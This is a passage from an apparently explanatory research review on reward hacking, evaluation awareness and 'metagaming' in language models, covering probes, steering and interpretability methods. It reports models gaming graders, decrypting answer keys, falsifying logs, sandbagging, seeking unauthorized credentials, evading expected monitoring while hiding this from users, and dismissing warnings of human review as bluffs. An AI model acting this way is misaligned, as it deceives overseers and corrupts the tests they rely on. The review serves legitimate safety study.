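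These abilities also helped forecast hacking. Among checkpoints that hacked on fewer than 5% of problems, those that showed little of the three abilities hacked on 5% twenty steps later, while those that showed a lot of them hacked on 37%. When the researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with all three abilities, hacking fell by 26 percentage points, while the model's accuracy on programming problems without a grader fell only from 61% to 59%.

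A model could also have these abilities without using them. When Beigi and colleagues switched the reward to the complete tests, hacking fell from 40% to 3%, but the model could still explain the loopholes about as often as before. After they switched back, frequent hacking returned within 22 steps. Of the models they compared, an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B showed the most ability but hacked less than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen (48% against 65%).

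The study comes close to linking prediction with grader targeting, but it has several gaps. The judges rated how specific the model's predictions were, not whether they were accurate. When the researchers asked the model what the tests might miss, they also told it that the tests were limited. And because they suppressed all three abilities together, the fall in hacking can't be attributed to prediction in particular. The suppression also made ordinary failures more common, so the researchers don't consider it a clean remedy.

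The order of events is also less conclusive than it looks. Hacking counted as frequent only once it reached 25% at two checkpoints in a row, so the model could have been earning reward from rarer hacks, and learning about the loopholes from them, long before then. In one example from Beigi and colleagues, the model used a loophole at step 40 while apparently believing that its program was correct. At step 140 it acknowledged that the program didn't solve the problem and submitted it because the tests would accept it. In that case the model exploited the loophole before it understood what it was doing, as the selection account would predict.

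When Zhang and colleagues skipped the reinforcement learning updates in their training, the model's predictions improved on all four sets of prompts, but the judge's average score for its answers stayed the same on HelpSteer2 and fell by about 0.7 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 points on Arena-Hard and WildBench. This is a small piece of evidence that better predictions don't by themselves lead to higher scores.

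So a model that predicts its scores better doesn't necessarily write higher-scoring answers. But in this experiment the model had little chance to use its predictions to improve its answers, because it made each prediction after finishing the answer. The fall in scores may be a side effect of the extra training. The researchers didn't measure bias. Zhang and colleagues warn that their method could help a model anticipate automated oversight and so game its evaluators.

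A model can raise its reward more directly if developers use the grade it gives itself as the reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) found that models then inflated their grades. This differs from targeting an outside grader because the model doesn't need to predict anyone else's opinion.

There is good evidence that models can learn to predict scores to some extent, and that training produces outputs that exploit graders. The main gap is that there is very little evidence that the ability to predict scores causes the exploitation. No published study appears to have measured both how accurately a model predicts the scores of a model judge or a person and how far the same model targets that grader. No study appears to have made a model better at predicting such scores and then checked whether its answers moved toward the grader's biases.

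An experiment could address this with a judge that has a deliberately added bias. Researchers would train one copy of a model to predict that judge's scores and another to predict the quality of the same answers with the bias removed. Both copies would then write several drafts, make a prediction for each and submit one. If the copy that could predict the bias submitted more of what the judge overrates, even when told that users didn't want it, that would be evidence of grader targeting. The researchers could then train both copies on the judge's scores. If that copy learned to exploit the bias sooner than the other, prediction would have made reward hacking easier, even if neither copy had targeted the judge beforehand.

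## Knowing when one is being evaluated

A model that can predict its grader's score could write for the grader when it is being graded and behave differently when it isn't, but only if it can tell the two situations apart. In the bus example, the model might keep the invented ridership figure for a judge who can't see the report and leave it out for a city official who can, but it would have to work out which of them will read the summary.

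Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test rather than in ordinary use, whether or not it writes this down. This is slightly narrower than recognizing a grader, since a monitor may also score a model's work in ordinary use. Researchers focus on tests because developers use them to predict how a model will behave after release, and a model will look safer than it is if it behaves well only when it suspects it is being tested. A test can also make a model look less safe than it is. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) point out in *EvalDetectBench* that a model may misbehave in a test because it has worked out that nothing it does there has real consequences.

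### Asking the model

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Needham and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic attempt. Li and colleagues report that the study used 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and that the best of nine frontier models reached an AUROC of 0.83, or 0.95 on transcripts of agents at work. AUROC measures how reliably a model rates test transcripts as more likely to be tests than real ones.

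Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with newer tests and more varied real conversations. They gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked up to five either-or questions about each. If $v_k$ is 1 when the answer to question $k$ points to a test and 0 when it points to real use, a transcript's score over $K$ questions is

$$P(\text{eval})=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k$$

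The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model in each commercial family did best. Google's AUROC rose from 0.76 to 0.87 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenAI's rose from 0.78 to 0.83.

The answers depended heavily on how the question was worded. GPT-5.4 read transcripts from two benchmarks of realistic work, one of them on programming. It almost never chose measurement when asked whether the motive was to get a task done or to measure performance, but when asked about the origin of the same transcripts, it attributed about 90% or more of them to a test. Both answers are defensible for a practical task used in a benchmark. Needham and colleagues had picked their questions to suit GPT-4.1, and Li and colleagues found that using a fixed set like this could lower another model's AUROC by up to 0.08.

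The choice of real conversations matters too. Every model Li and colleagues tested rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as most like real use, and the identity of the model that wrote a real conversation explained about 11% of the variance in scores. Part of a model's AUROC could therefore come from recognizing a writing style. Having another model rewrite the last few messages didn't remove the effect.

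Asking also suggests to the model that it may be in a test. If this raises its suspicion equally for all transcripts, the AUROC doesn't change, because it depends only on how the transcripts are ranked. But it could distort the result if suspicion rises more for ambiguous real conversations than for obvious tests. Li and colleagues regard their figures as an upper bound, reasoning that a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. That holds only if the model answers honestly, which neither they nor earlier researchers have checked.

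As a rough illustration, suppose such a model flags 80% of tests and wrongly flags 20% of real conversations. This corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.88 if its scores for tests and for real conversations follow normal distributions of equal width. If the model misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test, it would do so in 80% of real conversations and 20% of tests. Testers would underestimate the problem by a factor of four, but they would still see it. They might miss it in the many tests that are easier to recognize than average. On some benchmarks, three frontier models gave average scores above 0.83.

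### Counting what the model writes

Developers can also look for remarks about testing that a model makes in its answers and chain of thought without being asked, which avoids planting the idea with a question. A model judge usually counts these remarks, using a rubric that defines what qualifies. The rubric in *Value Leakage* (2026), a paper on how models' values affect their answers, counts a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" as awareness, though it scores it lower than a confident one. It also counts comments about a sandbox or an artificial scenario. A stricter rubric would produce lower rates from the same transcripts.

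Li and colleagues cite two reports of high rates. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of runs on one kind of test. Anthropic reported that stated awareness rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, so counts of how often models mention tests are usually treated as a lower bound on how often they recognize them. Models that don't write out their reasoning mention tests in under 1% of runs, but Apollo saw no obvious sign in their behavior that they were unaware. The counts can also overstate how often models believe they are being tested, since a model that writes "this might be a test" may go on to treat the situation as real.

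### Probes and steering

Researchers examine a model's internal activity to find awareness of being evaluated that the model doesn't write down. A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers called an activation. If the model distinguishes tests from real use, some pattern in these numbers should differ between the two.

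A linear probe looks for such a pattern. In the simplest version, researchers write pairs of prompts that describe the same situation, except that one of each pair presents it as a test. They record the model's activations on all the prompts and average them within each group. The difference between the averages gives a direction $w$:

$$w=\bar{h}_{\text{test}}-\bar{h}_{\text{no test}}$$

The probe's score for a new activation $h$ is $w\cdot h$, which increases the further $h$ lies in the direction of the test prompts. Other probes get the direction from a fitted classifier but use it in the same way.

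*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear probes separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it studied, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, so the models' activations contained some information about the difference. But a probe responds to whatever distinguishes its two sets of prompts, which may be a topic or a style rather than the model's belief that it is being tested. A probe built from prompts containing the words "this is a test" might give a high score to a real conversation with a teacher writing an exam. Anthropic built a probe from prompts of this kind for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it offered only to selected partners in April 2026, and found it noisy.

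Researchers can also use the direction to change the model's behavior, which is known as steering. While the model is running, they add a multiple of $w$ to its activations:

$$h'=h+\alpha w$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes the model towards treating the situation as a test, and a negative one pushes it away. A probe can show only that the information is present. If steering changes the model's behavior, that is evidence that the model uses the information, although the direction may also carry other information.

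### Turning activations into words

A probe can answer only the question its builders had in mind. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method that produces a readable description of an activation without a question. It uses two further models, both made from copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer $V$, receives an activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor $R$, sees only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes the reconstruction as close as possible:

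$$\min_{V,R}\ \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-R(V(h))\rVert^2$$

The verbalizer does well in this training only if its text carries information about the activation. Without preparation, the copies wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained them on summaries of the text that produced each activation. After the full training, the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

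The formula doesn't require the descriptions to be true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some of them experimentally. When Claude Opus 4.6 was halfway through a couplet about someone grabbing a carrot, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit, the rhyme it was about to use. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, changed related words to match, and ran both versions through the reconstructor. They then steered the model with the difference between the two results. In about half of the attempts, the model ended the poem with the new rhyme.

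The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a specific source that the passage never mentions. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than statements about details, and statements that recur over several tokens are more often true. Researchers found these patterns in claims they could check against the text, which they can't do for claims about what the model believes.

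To measure evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took descriptions of 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses and had a judge model look for signs that Opus had recognized a test. One sign was enough to flag the whole transcript. In one safety test, Opus reads that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use as blackmail. In one run of this test, Opus declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

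Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the method is sensitive to small error rates. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 40% of transcripts would be flagged. In practice, the method flagged only 2 of 50 real programming sessions (4%), both about designing tests, and the researchers took this rate as a rough level of noise. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote about being tested. However, 2 cases out of 50 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation only slightly above 5% may not differ from real use.

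Two experiments provide better evidence. In the first, the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from evaluation awareness on six evaluations, and the share of flagged transcripts rose or fell accordingly on all six. In the second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice question about a chemical spectrum became a message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab. The share of flagged transcripts fell or stayed the same on every evaluation, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

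The method also misses cases. On the blackmail test, it found awareness less often than the model's writing revealed it, because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response several thousand tokens long. It often found no awareness even in the tokens next to an explicit remark about testing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore recommend comparing rates between evaluations or conditions, and warn that a rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

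### Rates in recent models

Anthropic applied the verbalizer to Mythos Preview's turns in simulated audit conversations, after removing the scenarios that mentioned testing or monitoring. Anthropic found written or internal signs of awareness of being tested in 7.6% of turns. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 83.0% showed no signs. In most of the 7.6%, the model wrote nothing about a test.

The rate is higher when Anthropic counts conversations or full investigations instead of turns. About 29% of conversations contained some unwritten awareness of being tested, as did a majority of investigations, each of which could include several conversations. Some investigations ended with a debriefing that discussed the test openly, which probably raised the figure for investigations. Recognizing a test once can affect everything the model does afterwards, so the share of turns may understate how many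 conversations awareness could influence.

For comparison, Anthropic looked at about 2,700 turns from its own staff's programming sessions and found internal signs of awareness in seven (roughly 0.3%). This large gap may partly reflect differences in content, because the audits that produced the most awareness involved threats of shutdown, great autonomy in high-stakes situations, or the discovery of wrongdoing. Anthropic acknowledges that real high-stakes conversations might trigger more false alarms than the programming sessions did.

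In some of these cases, recognizing the test made no visible difference to behavior. In one audit, a simulated credit union customer asked about adding a beneficiary and hinted at suicidal intentions. Mythos Preview gently offered crisis resources. Its written reasoning treated the customer as someone who might be in distress, while the verbalizer's output described an AI safety test. The reply would have been appropriate whether or not the customer was real. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in the model's alignment scores between the scenarios that most often triggered awareness and the others.

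For newer models, Anthropic has reported a different measure, in which an investigator model with interpretability tools examines each audit transcript and a judge scores the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more requires internal evidence that connects the awareness to a concrete choice or action. According to cheema, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

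These figures can't be compared with Mythos Preview's 7.6%, which is a share of turns and doesn't require that awareness affected behavior. If the judge is right, the new figures are also more worrying, because in two-fifths of the audits Mythos 5.2 did something partly because it recognized a test. But the judge infers this from internal readouts, without altering the model's awareness to see whether its choice changes. cheema mainly objects that Anthropic doesn't estimate how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or whether it made the behavior better or worse.

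Other recent reports are less specific. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 said it was being tested much more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behavior were only modest. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI warns that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, and that readers should weigh this lack of failures alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. OpenAI reports separately on metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded.

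### Suppressing awareness

To learn whether awareness of being tested improves a model's behavior, researchers can suppress that awareness and repeat the tests. Anthropic did this with an early version of Mythos Preview, using three directions from paired prompts. The first contrasted agents that did and didn't recognize a test, the second contrasted situations with and without monitoring, and the third contrasted agents that did and didn't behave differently when observed. Anthropic subtracted each direction at about the greatest strength that didn't make the model's output strange.

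Any disturbance to a model's activations might worsen its behavior, so Anthropic also steered with directions unrelated to testing, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and leaving it. Suppressing the three awareness directions reduced the model's remarks about testing and moderately increased its misaligned behavior, while the unrelated directions had effects that were weaker or indistinguishable from chance. Even with awareness suppressed, the model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

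Cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model increased the most. Cooperation with harmful instructions from an application's developer increased less. Deception increased slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for it, and power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. If these results carry over to the final version, ordinary audits made Mythos Preview look somewhat safer than it was, mainly in how it responds to misuse.

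Other work also suggests that awareness affects behavior. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies, including Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which steering these representations changed safety-relevant behavior. Apollo Research, which ran its own tests of Sonnet 4.5, concluded more cautiously that it couldn't rule out evaluation awareness as a partial explanation for the model's low rates of deception, according to Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025).

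Suppression is an imperfect test because a direction can represent more than one concept. Harmful requests are common in safety tests, so the pattern for "this is a test" may overlap with the pattern for "this person is trying to manipulate me." Subtracting it could make the model less suspicious of the request as well as less aware of the test. This would explain why cooperation with misuse rose most, and the experiment would then overstate the effect of awareness. Steering with a direction about trains doesn't control for this, because that direction is also unrelated to suspicion.

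Another of Anthropic's experiments on Mythos Preview shows how unpredictable steering can be. In one programming session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials it wasn't supposed to have. Anthropic identified an internal feature associated with unsafe and risky code. Weakening the feature made the model search less, because it did the task by ordinary means instead. Strengthening the feature also made the model search less, because it began to refuse the task as unsafe. Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and disapproval of it.

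When suppression has little effect on a behavior, awareness might not matter for that behavior, or steering might have removed only part of the awareness. Anthropic had to keep the steering weak to avoid strange output, and some stated awareness could remain. The small changes in power-seeking and self-preservation are encouraging, but they don't prove the model would behave the same way if it were convinced the situation was real.

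### Inducing awareness

Researchers can tell a model that it is being tested without access to its internals. In a line added to the prompt, peralice told the models both that they were in a test and that the test measured agent behavior. This reduced cheating by Claude Fable 5.2 much more than by Fable 5.1. Fable 5.2 might have cheated less because it recognized that it was being tested, because it could now predict what the grader would penalize, or because it took the line as a reminder to behave. Mentioning a benchmark of programming speed instead would help to separate these explanations.

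peralice also ran Fable 5.2 on a larger set of environments designed to tempt models into cheating. It cheated in about 10% of runs on average, nearly all of them in two environments, while Opus 5.5 cheated in about 30%. This looked like a large improvement in honesty. But Fable 5.2 also exploited flaws in a task from an ordinary programming benchmark, and in some runs it misreported the numbers in its own code. peralice's tentative conclusion is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as often as Opus 5.5. If so, the improvement is mostly confined to environments that a model can recognize as traps, and the average from such environments says little about how often the model cheats elsewhere.

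### Results that developers can't use

Awareness can also spoil tests of ability. BrowseComp measures how well a model finds obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognized the benchmark and decrypted its answer key. The grader would score a correct answer obtained this way the same as one found by searching, even though it doesn't show that the model could have found the information that way.

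When a model knows it is being tested for alignment, the results can be too unreliable to report. In 2025, Anthropic tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, meant to tempt a model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. In all three families, the model often wrote that it was in a test. In a system card passage that Willison (2025) quotes in a blog post, Anthropic says it withheld the full results for this reason and mentions similar behavior in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

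If Anthropic had discarded the runs in which Haiku 4.5 mentioned a test and reported the rest, the reported runs would probably still have included some in which the model recognized the test without saying so. The suite consisted of many variations on the same three scenarios, so a model that recognized a scenario as a test in one run had probably recognized it in others.

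## Written reasoning about the grader, and the actions that go with it

A model that suspects it is being tested may start to reason about what the test rewards. The model in the bus example might write in its chain of thought that the judge will want a figure and probably can't see the report. Remarks like this are the most direct sign that a model is thinking about its grader. They became much more common while OpenAI was training o3, a reasoning model it released in 2025.

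Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) documented the change in a post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. Schoen and Nitishinskaya use the word for a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task.

### What counts as metagaming

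Two of their tests give clear examples. The Impossible Coding Task gives a model a software problem it can't solve and checks whether it falsely claims success. A late checkpoint of o3 reasoned about whether hidden tests would run after it submitted its work and expose its workaround. Log Falsification pushes the model towards a goal while its readings exceed a limit, which gives it a reason to falsify them. The checkpoint speculated that another language model would score how believable its answer was. If the prompt had described all of the grading, reasoning about it would not have counted as metagaming.

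Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, because a model can reason about a monitor without determining whether it is in a test. One Log Falsification transcript from the checkpoint mentions both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". Schoen and Nitishinskaya also steered the late checkpoint and the released o3 with directions meant to separate tests from real use. The results were mixed, and in some cases steering either way removed the misbehavior. They took this as support for their view that the distinction between tests and real use is the wrong concept for this model.

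To count metagaming, the researchers had a model judge read each chain of thought. Searching for words such as "grader" would have missed some of it. As training went on, o3 increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for oversight outside the scenario, and the researchers had to read many transcripts before they noticed. It also wrote "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organization, for nearly anything to do with safety or testing. In the five tests they studied most closely, "Redwood" appeared more often than "OpenAI".

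### Growth during o3's training

The growth happened during a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to improve o3's capabilities, before any safety training. On alignment tests, the share of samples in which the model wrote that its alignment was being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tasks. On difficult engineering tests, that share stayed at zero. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of test.

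Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because in Log Falsification the share of samples with metagaming climbed steadily while the amount of reasoning per sample stayed roughly constant. o3 also got no better at telling tests from real use when asked directly. Training therefore seems to have made it more likely to bring up the subject, without making it much better at recognizing a test.

How often the model remarked on being evaluated depended on the incentives. In a test called Sandbagging QA, the model learns that scoring above a threshold on a set of questions will block its deployment, which gives it a reason to answer badly on purpose. These remarks became much more common in this test during training, but not in a second version where scoring *below* the threshold blocked deployment. The model was told in both versions that it was being evaluated, so a general habit of commenting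 on evaluations can't explain the increase.

The model's actions changed less than its reasoning. In another test, the model fills in a private survey about the powers it would like, then must give a copy to a safety board that will deny upgrades if the answers look too power-seeking. Over training, the model considered a growing range of theories about what the test rewarded, but it misbehaved about as often at the end as at the start. The researchers also detected very little successful reward hacking in the training environments throughout this period, so the model probably didn't learn to metagame mainly by being rewarded for cheating. Thinking about how a task will be checked can also help a model do the task properly, especially if the instructions are incomplete.

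### From the late checkpoint to the released model

OpenAI gave o3 further training, including safety training, before releasing it. The table compares the late checkpoint with the released model on three tests. For two of those tests, it also shows how often the model falsified the log or answered badly on purpose.

| Test | Metagaming, late checkpoint → released o3 | Misbehavior, late checkpoint → released o3 |
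|---|---|---|
| Log Falsification | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Impossible Coding Task | 62.1% → 58.3% | – |
| Sandbagging QA | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

Metagaming almost vanished in Log Falsification, barely changed in another test and more than doubled in the third, so an average over the three would hide these differences. The drop in Log Falsification may be a success for safety training, but the model could also have learned to leave its thoughts about the grader out of its reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say they can't yet tell which happened.

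Metagaming is rare in real use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of recent conversations inside OpenAI with Codex, the company's programming agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in public ChatGPT traffic. These two rates can't be compared, since they come from different models and one counts conversations while the other counts turns. Both may be too low, because people reviewed only what an automatic monitor had flagged. But both are thousands of times lower than the released o3's rate on the Impossible Coding Task. Unlike most ordinary requests, the tests create a conflict between doing the task and being honest about it.

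Later models show a similar gap. OpenAI reports in its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) that the model metagamed slightly more than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, with especially high rates on impossible programming tasks. When OpenAI had the model continue real conversations in a simulated environment, the rate was close to zero. During training, metagaming varied a lot between datasets and rose slightly overall.

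In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote about being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. The opposite result above can also be right, because Apollo counted a narrower kind of remark on different tests. According to the AI news publication Transformer, the later model GPT-6 Astra wrote about being evaluated much more than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

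### A hint about reward against an instruction

Long transcripts from elaborate scenarios are hard to interpret, so the researchers also built a toy environment with a much simpler conflict. The user asks for an even number, but other text in the prompt indicates that the grader rewards odd ones. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* includes a transcript from a task of this kind, in which a late o3 checkpoint recognizes that the grader rewards something other than what the user asked for and decides to give the answer the grader rewards.

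The late checkpoint followed the hint more often than either an early checkpoint or the released o3. Rewording the instructions changed the rates but not this order. Renaming the reward didn't remove the behavior, so the model was not just reacting to the word "reward". When the researchers wrote the hint in an obscure programming language that is notoriously hard to read, the late checkpoint still sometimes decoded it step by step in its chain of thought and then followed it.

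The model may have followed the hint because the prompt confused it. When a prompt asks for an even number and also mentions a reward for odd ones, a reader could reasonably take the second part as the real request. The researchers therefore added increasingly emphatic statements that following the hint would be misaligned and that they did not want it. The late checkpoint still followed it some of the time. It also did so when the prompt said that an audit was almost certain, or that people would read its reasoning whenever it took the hint. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the warning was a bluff and that nobody would check so many transcripts.

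In this setting, the experiment shows a growing preference for what the prompt says about reward over what the user asks for. It doesn't test score prediction, because the prompt supplies the information about the grader. The result also doesn't extend consistently to other tasks. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* compared the two checkpoints on five kinds of test that put information about graders in the prompt or the model's files, or asked the model about its priorities. The early checkpoint was more inclined to side with the grader on two of them, the late checkpoint was more inclined to on two others, and they tied on the fifth.

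### Actions aimed at the grader

A model that writes about its grader may still do the task as asked, so researchers have also looked at what models do. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, 30% to 32% of transcripts from the two o3 checkpoints included written statements that the model was trying to satisfy a grader, and 39% to 42% ended in actions aimed at the grader. In one example, the model found a grading script that checked its code for a particular pattern, and added that pattern, which had nothing to do with the task.

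Actions were more common than written reasons because the model judge that labeled the transcripts could count an action that clearly suited the grader even if the transcript gave no reason for it. This helps catch unstated motives but risks counting coincidences, since some programs will contain double quotation marks whether or not the grader prefers them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* calls these labels noisy, and they show no clear rise between the early and late checkpoints.

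Searching for the grader is easier to identify. On tests where the checkpoints could run commands on a computer, they looked for grading scripts, rubrics or answer keys in roughly a quarter to a third of samples, and the late checkpoint did so more often. These tests were built to tempt models, and one hid a grading script in the model's workspace. The count also includes cases where a model came across the script while exploring the files for its task and then opened it. A search doesn't prove an intention to cheat, since a programmer might read a test file to find out what a function should do.

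Some of the clearest cases come from evaluations of released models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some cases, the model tried to extract information about hidden tests or expected answers instead of solving the problem. METR notes that the wording of its prompts and task instructions may affect the rate.

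There was so much cheating that METR could not get a reliable measure of the model's ability. It estimates how long a task, timed by how long it takes people, can be before a model succeeds only half the time. When it counted cheating as failure, the estimate was about 11.3 hours. When it counted cheating as success, the estimate rose above 270 hours. Discarding the affected attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400, because hardly any data remained for the longest tasks. (OpenAI had the right to review METR's report before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.)

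OpenAI suggests that the cheating may reflect both better instruction following and training that made the model more persistent. A persistent model may keep trying approaches until one works, including approaches the task forbids. It can do this without predicting its score, and a model that can read the hidden tests doesn't need to predict what they contain. The amount of cheating varies with the test. In the UK AI Security Institute's evaluations of hacking skills, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted to cheat in 12% of samples, compared with 15% for GPT-5.5.

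Another of the institute's tests came closer to showing a model acting on a prediction. The institute gave models machine learning tasks and told them to aim for impossibly good scores. GPT-5.6 Sol showed signs of anticipating how it might be monitored, and sometimes took more sophisticated steps than GPT-5.5 to avoid the checks it expected. In its reasoning, it often called its strategy cheating, but it played this down or left it out when it summarized its work for the user.

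A model that predicts someone will check its work might even aim for a lower score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* cites a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, in which the model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect one "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

There is less evidence about the newest models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wants. This is a commentator's impression from the model's first days in public use. The same behavior could also come from habits that scored well with the graders used in training.

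### Wrong guesses about the grader

A model can write at length about its grader and still be wrong about what the grader rewards. In Apollo's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model was completely wrong about the purpose of an assessment of sandbagging (deliberately performing below one's ability) in about 70% of samples. A model might also correctly recognize that a test concerns alignment but conclude that it rewards following every instruction, when the test was written to see whether the model would refuse a dangerous one. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give this as an example of metagaming, which doesn't require the model to be right.

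Models can misjudge a test even when the prompt states the grader's preference. In one transcript, the late o3 checkpoint read that the grader preferred double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership preferred single ones. It first concluded that it needed double quotation marks to score well, but then considered whether the test was about obeying a higher authority even if that meant a lower grade, and submitted code with single quotation marks. Such cases were rare among the o3 checkpoints and more common with the later model GPT-5.5, which in one sample called the stated preference a possible "trap".

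The late checkpoint's reasoning often alternated between several theories like these. If a transcript contains enough theories, one will probably be close to the truth, and a reader who knows how the test works can easily pick it out afterwards. To make a prediction, the model must settle on an answer before it sees the result. Zhang and colleagues required this by having their model write down five scores, but counting metagaming doesn't require it.

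A model can also misjudge a test's purpose and still predict its score correctly. For example, it may mistake a test of honesty for a test of programming but correctly predict that its program will pass. Apollo's 70% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well GPT-5.6 Sol would forecast its scores. To measure that, researchers could ask the model to forecast its score in the same scenarios and check whether its forecasts are more accurate in transcripts with more metagaming.

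### Is this just reading the task carefully?

Some of what the monitors flag could be ordinary interpretation. A model sees only text and has to work out who wrote it and what they want. Somebody invented the Log Falsification scenario to learn something, and a perceptive reader might well notice. Programmers routinely allow for tests they can't see, so a model that does the same on a programming task is behaving sensibly. On this view, the line between a task's story and the world outside it exists mainly in the minds of the people who wrote the test, and expecting the model to respect that line is unreasonable.

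This objection is right about many individual passages. OpenAI says some metagaming doesn't affect a test's validity. For example, if a test measures whether a model can write in capital letters, it may not matter that the model also thinks about unit tests. The growth during o3's training doesn't refute the objection, because a model that was getting better at interpreting its instructions might also think more about where they came from.

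Other passages are much harder to explain as interpretation. In one Sandbagging QA transcript, the instructions told the late checkpoint not to use code for its calculations. The model understood this but considered running code anyway in its private reasoning. It was only trying to work out whether it would be caught, and it obeyed after deciding that it would be. The toy environment results are also hard to explain as interpretation, since the late checkpoint sometimes used the hint even after the prompt had said plainly that nobody wanted it to.

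A count of metagaming includes both reasoning about what the user wants and reasoning about what the grader will notice, so the total doesn't show how often a model is looking for ways around its instructions. Counting the two separately would be more useful.

### Is it an excuse for a choice already made?

Another objection is that the model does reason about its grader, but this reasoning doesn't determine what it does. Capabilities training may give a model a strong tendency to complete tasks by any means, while it has also learned to present itself as a well-behaved assistant. When these conflict, the model can conveniently reconcile them by concluding that "the grader probably wants this". Some o3 transcripts seem to fit this account. The model correctly works out what the task is and how it will be graded, then convinces itself that the grader rewards breaking an explicit rule. Its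 conclusion that a warning of human review was a bluff is similarly convenient.

The survey test also fits this objection, since the model's reasoning about reward changed a great deal while its rate of misbehavior hardly changed. In Log Falsification, metagaming and misbehavior disappeared together. The objection can explain this too, since a model that stopped cheating would no longer need an excuse, but the same result would follow if the reasoning had been causing the cheating.

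The rates in the table show that metagaming can't always be an excuse for misbehavior. In Sandbagging QA, the released o3 metagamed in 54.5% of samples and misbehaved in 10.8%, so at least 43.7% of samples contained metagaming but no misbehavior to excuse. Misbehavior evidently doesn't require a written excuse either. In Log Falsification, the late checkpoint misbehaved in 95.2% of samples and metagamed in 54.9%, so in at least 40.3% it misbehaved without writing anything that the monitor counted as metagaming.

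Some evidence also suggests that thoughts about tests and graders can affect what a model does. In earlier experiments, recognizing alignment tests changed how often the released o3 misbehaved, and changing what o3 checkpoints believed about their grader changed their choices. Late in o3's training, reasoning about the grader also seemed to go along with higher reward, including on tasks where the model did nothing wrong. If this reasoning helped the model earn reward, training would have strengthened it whether or not it began as an excuse.

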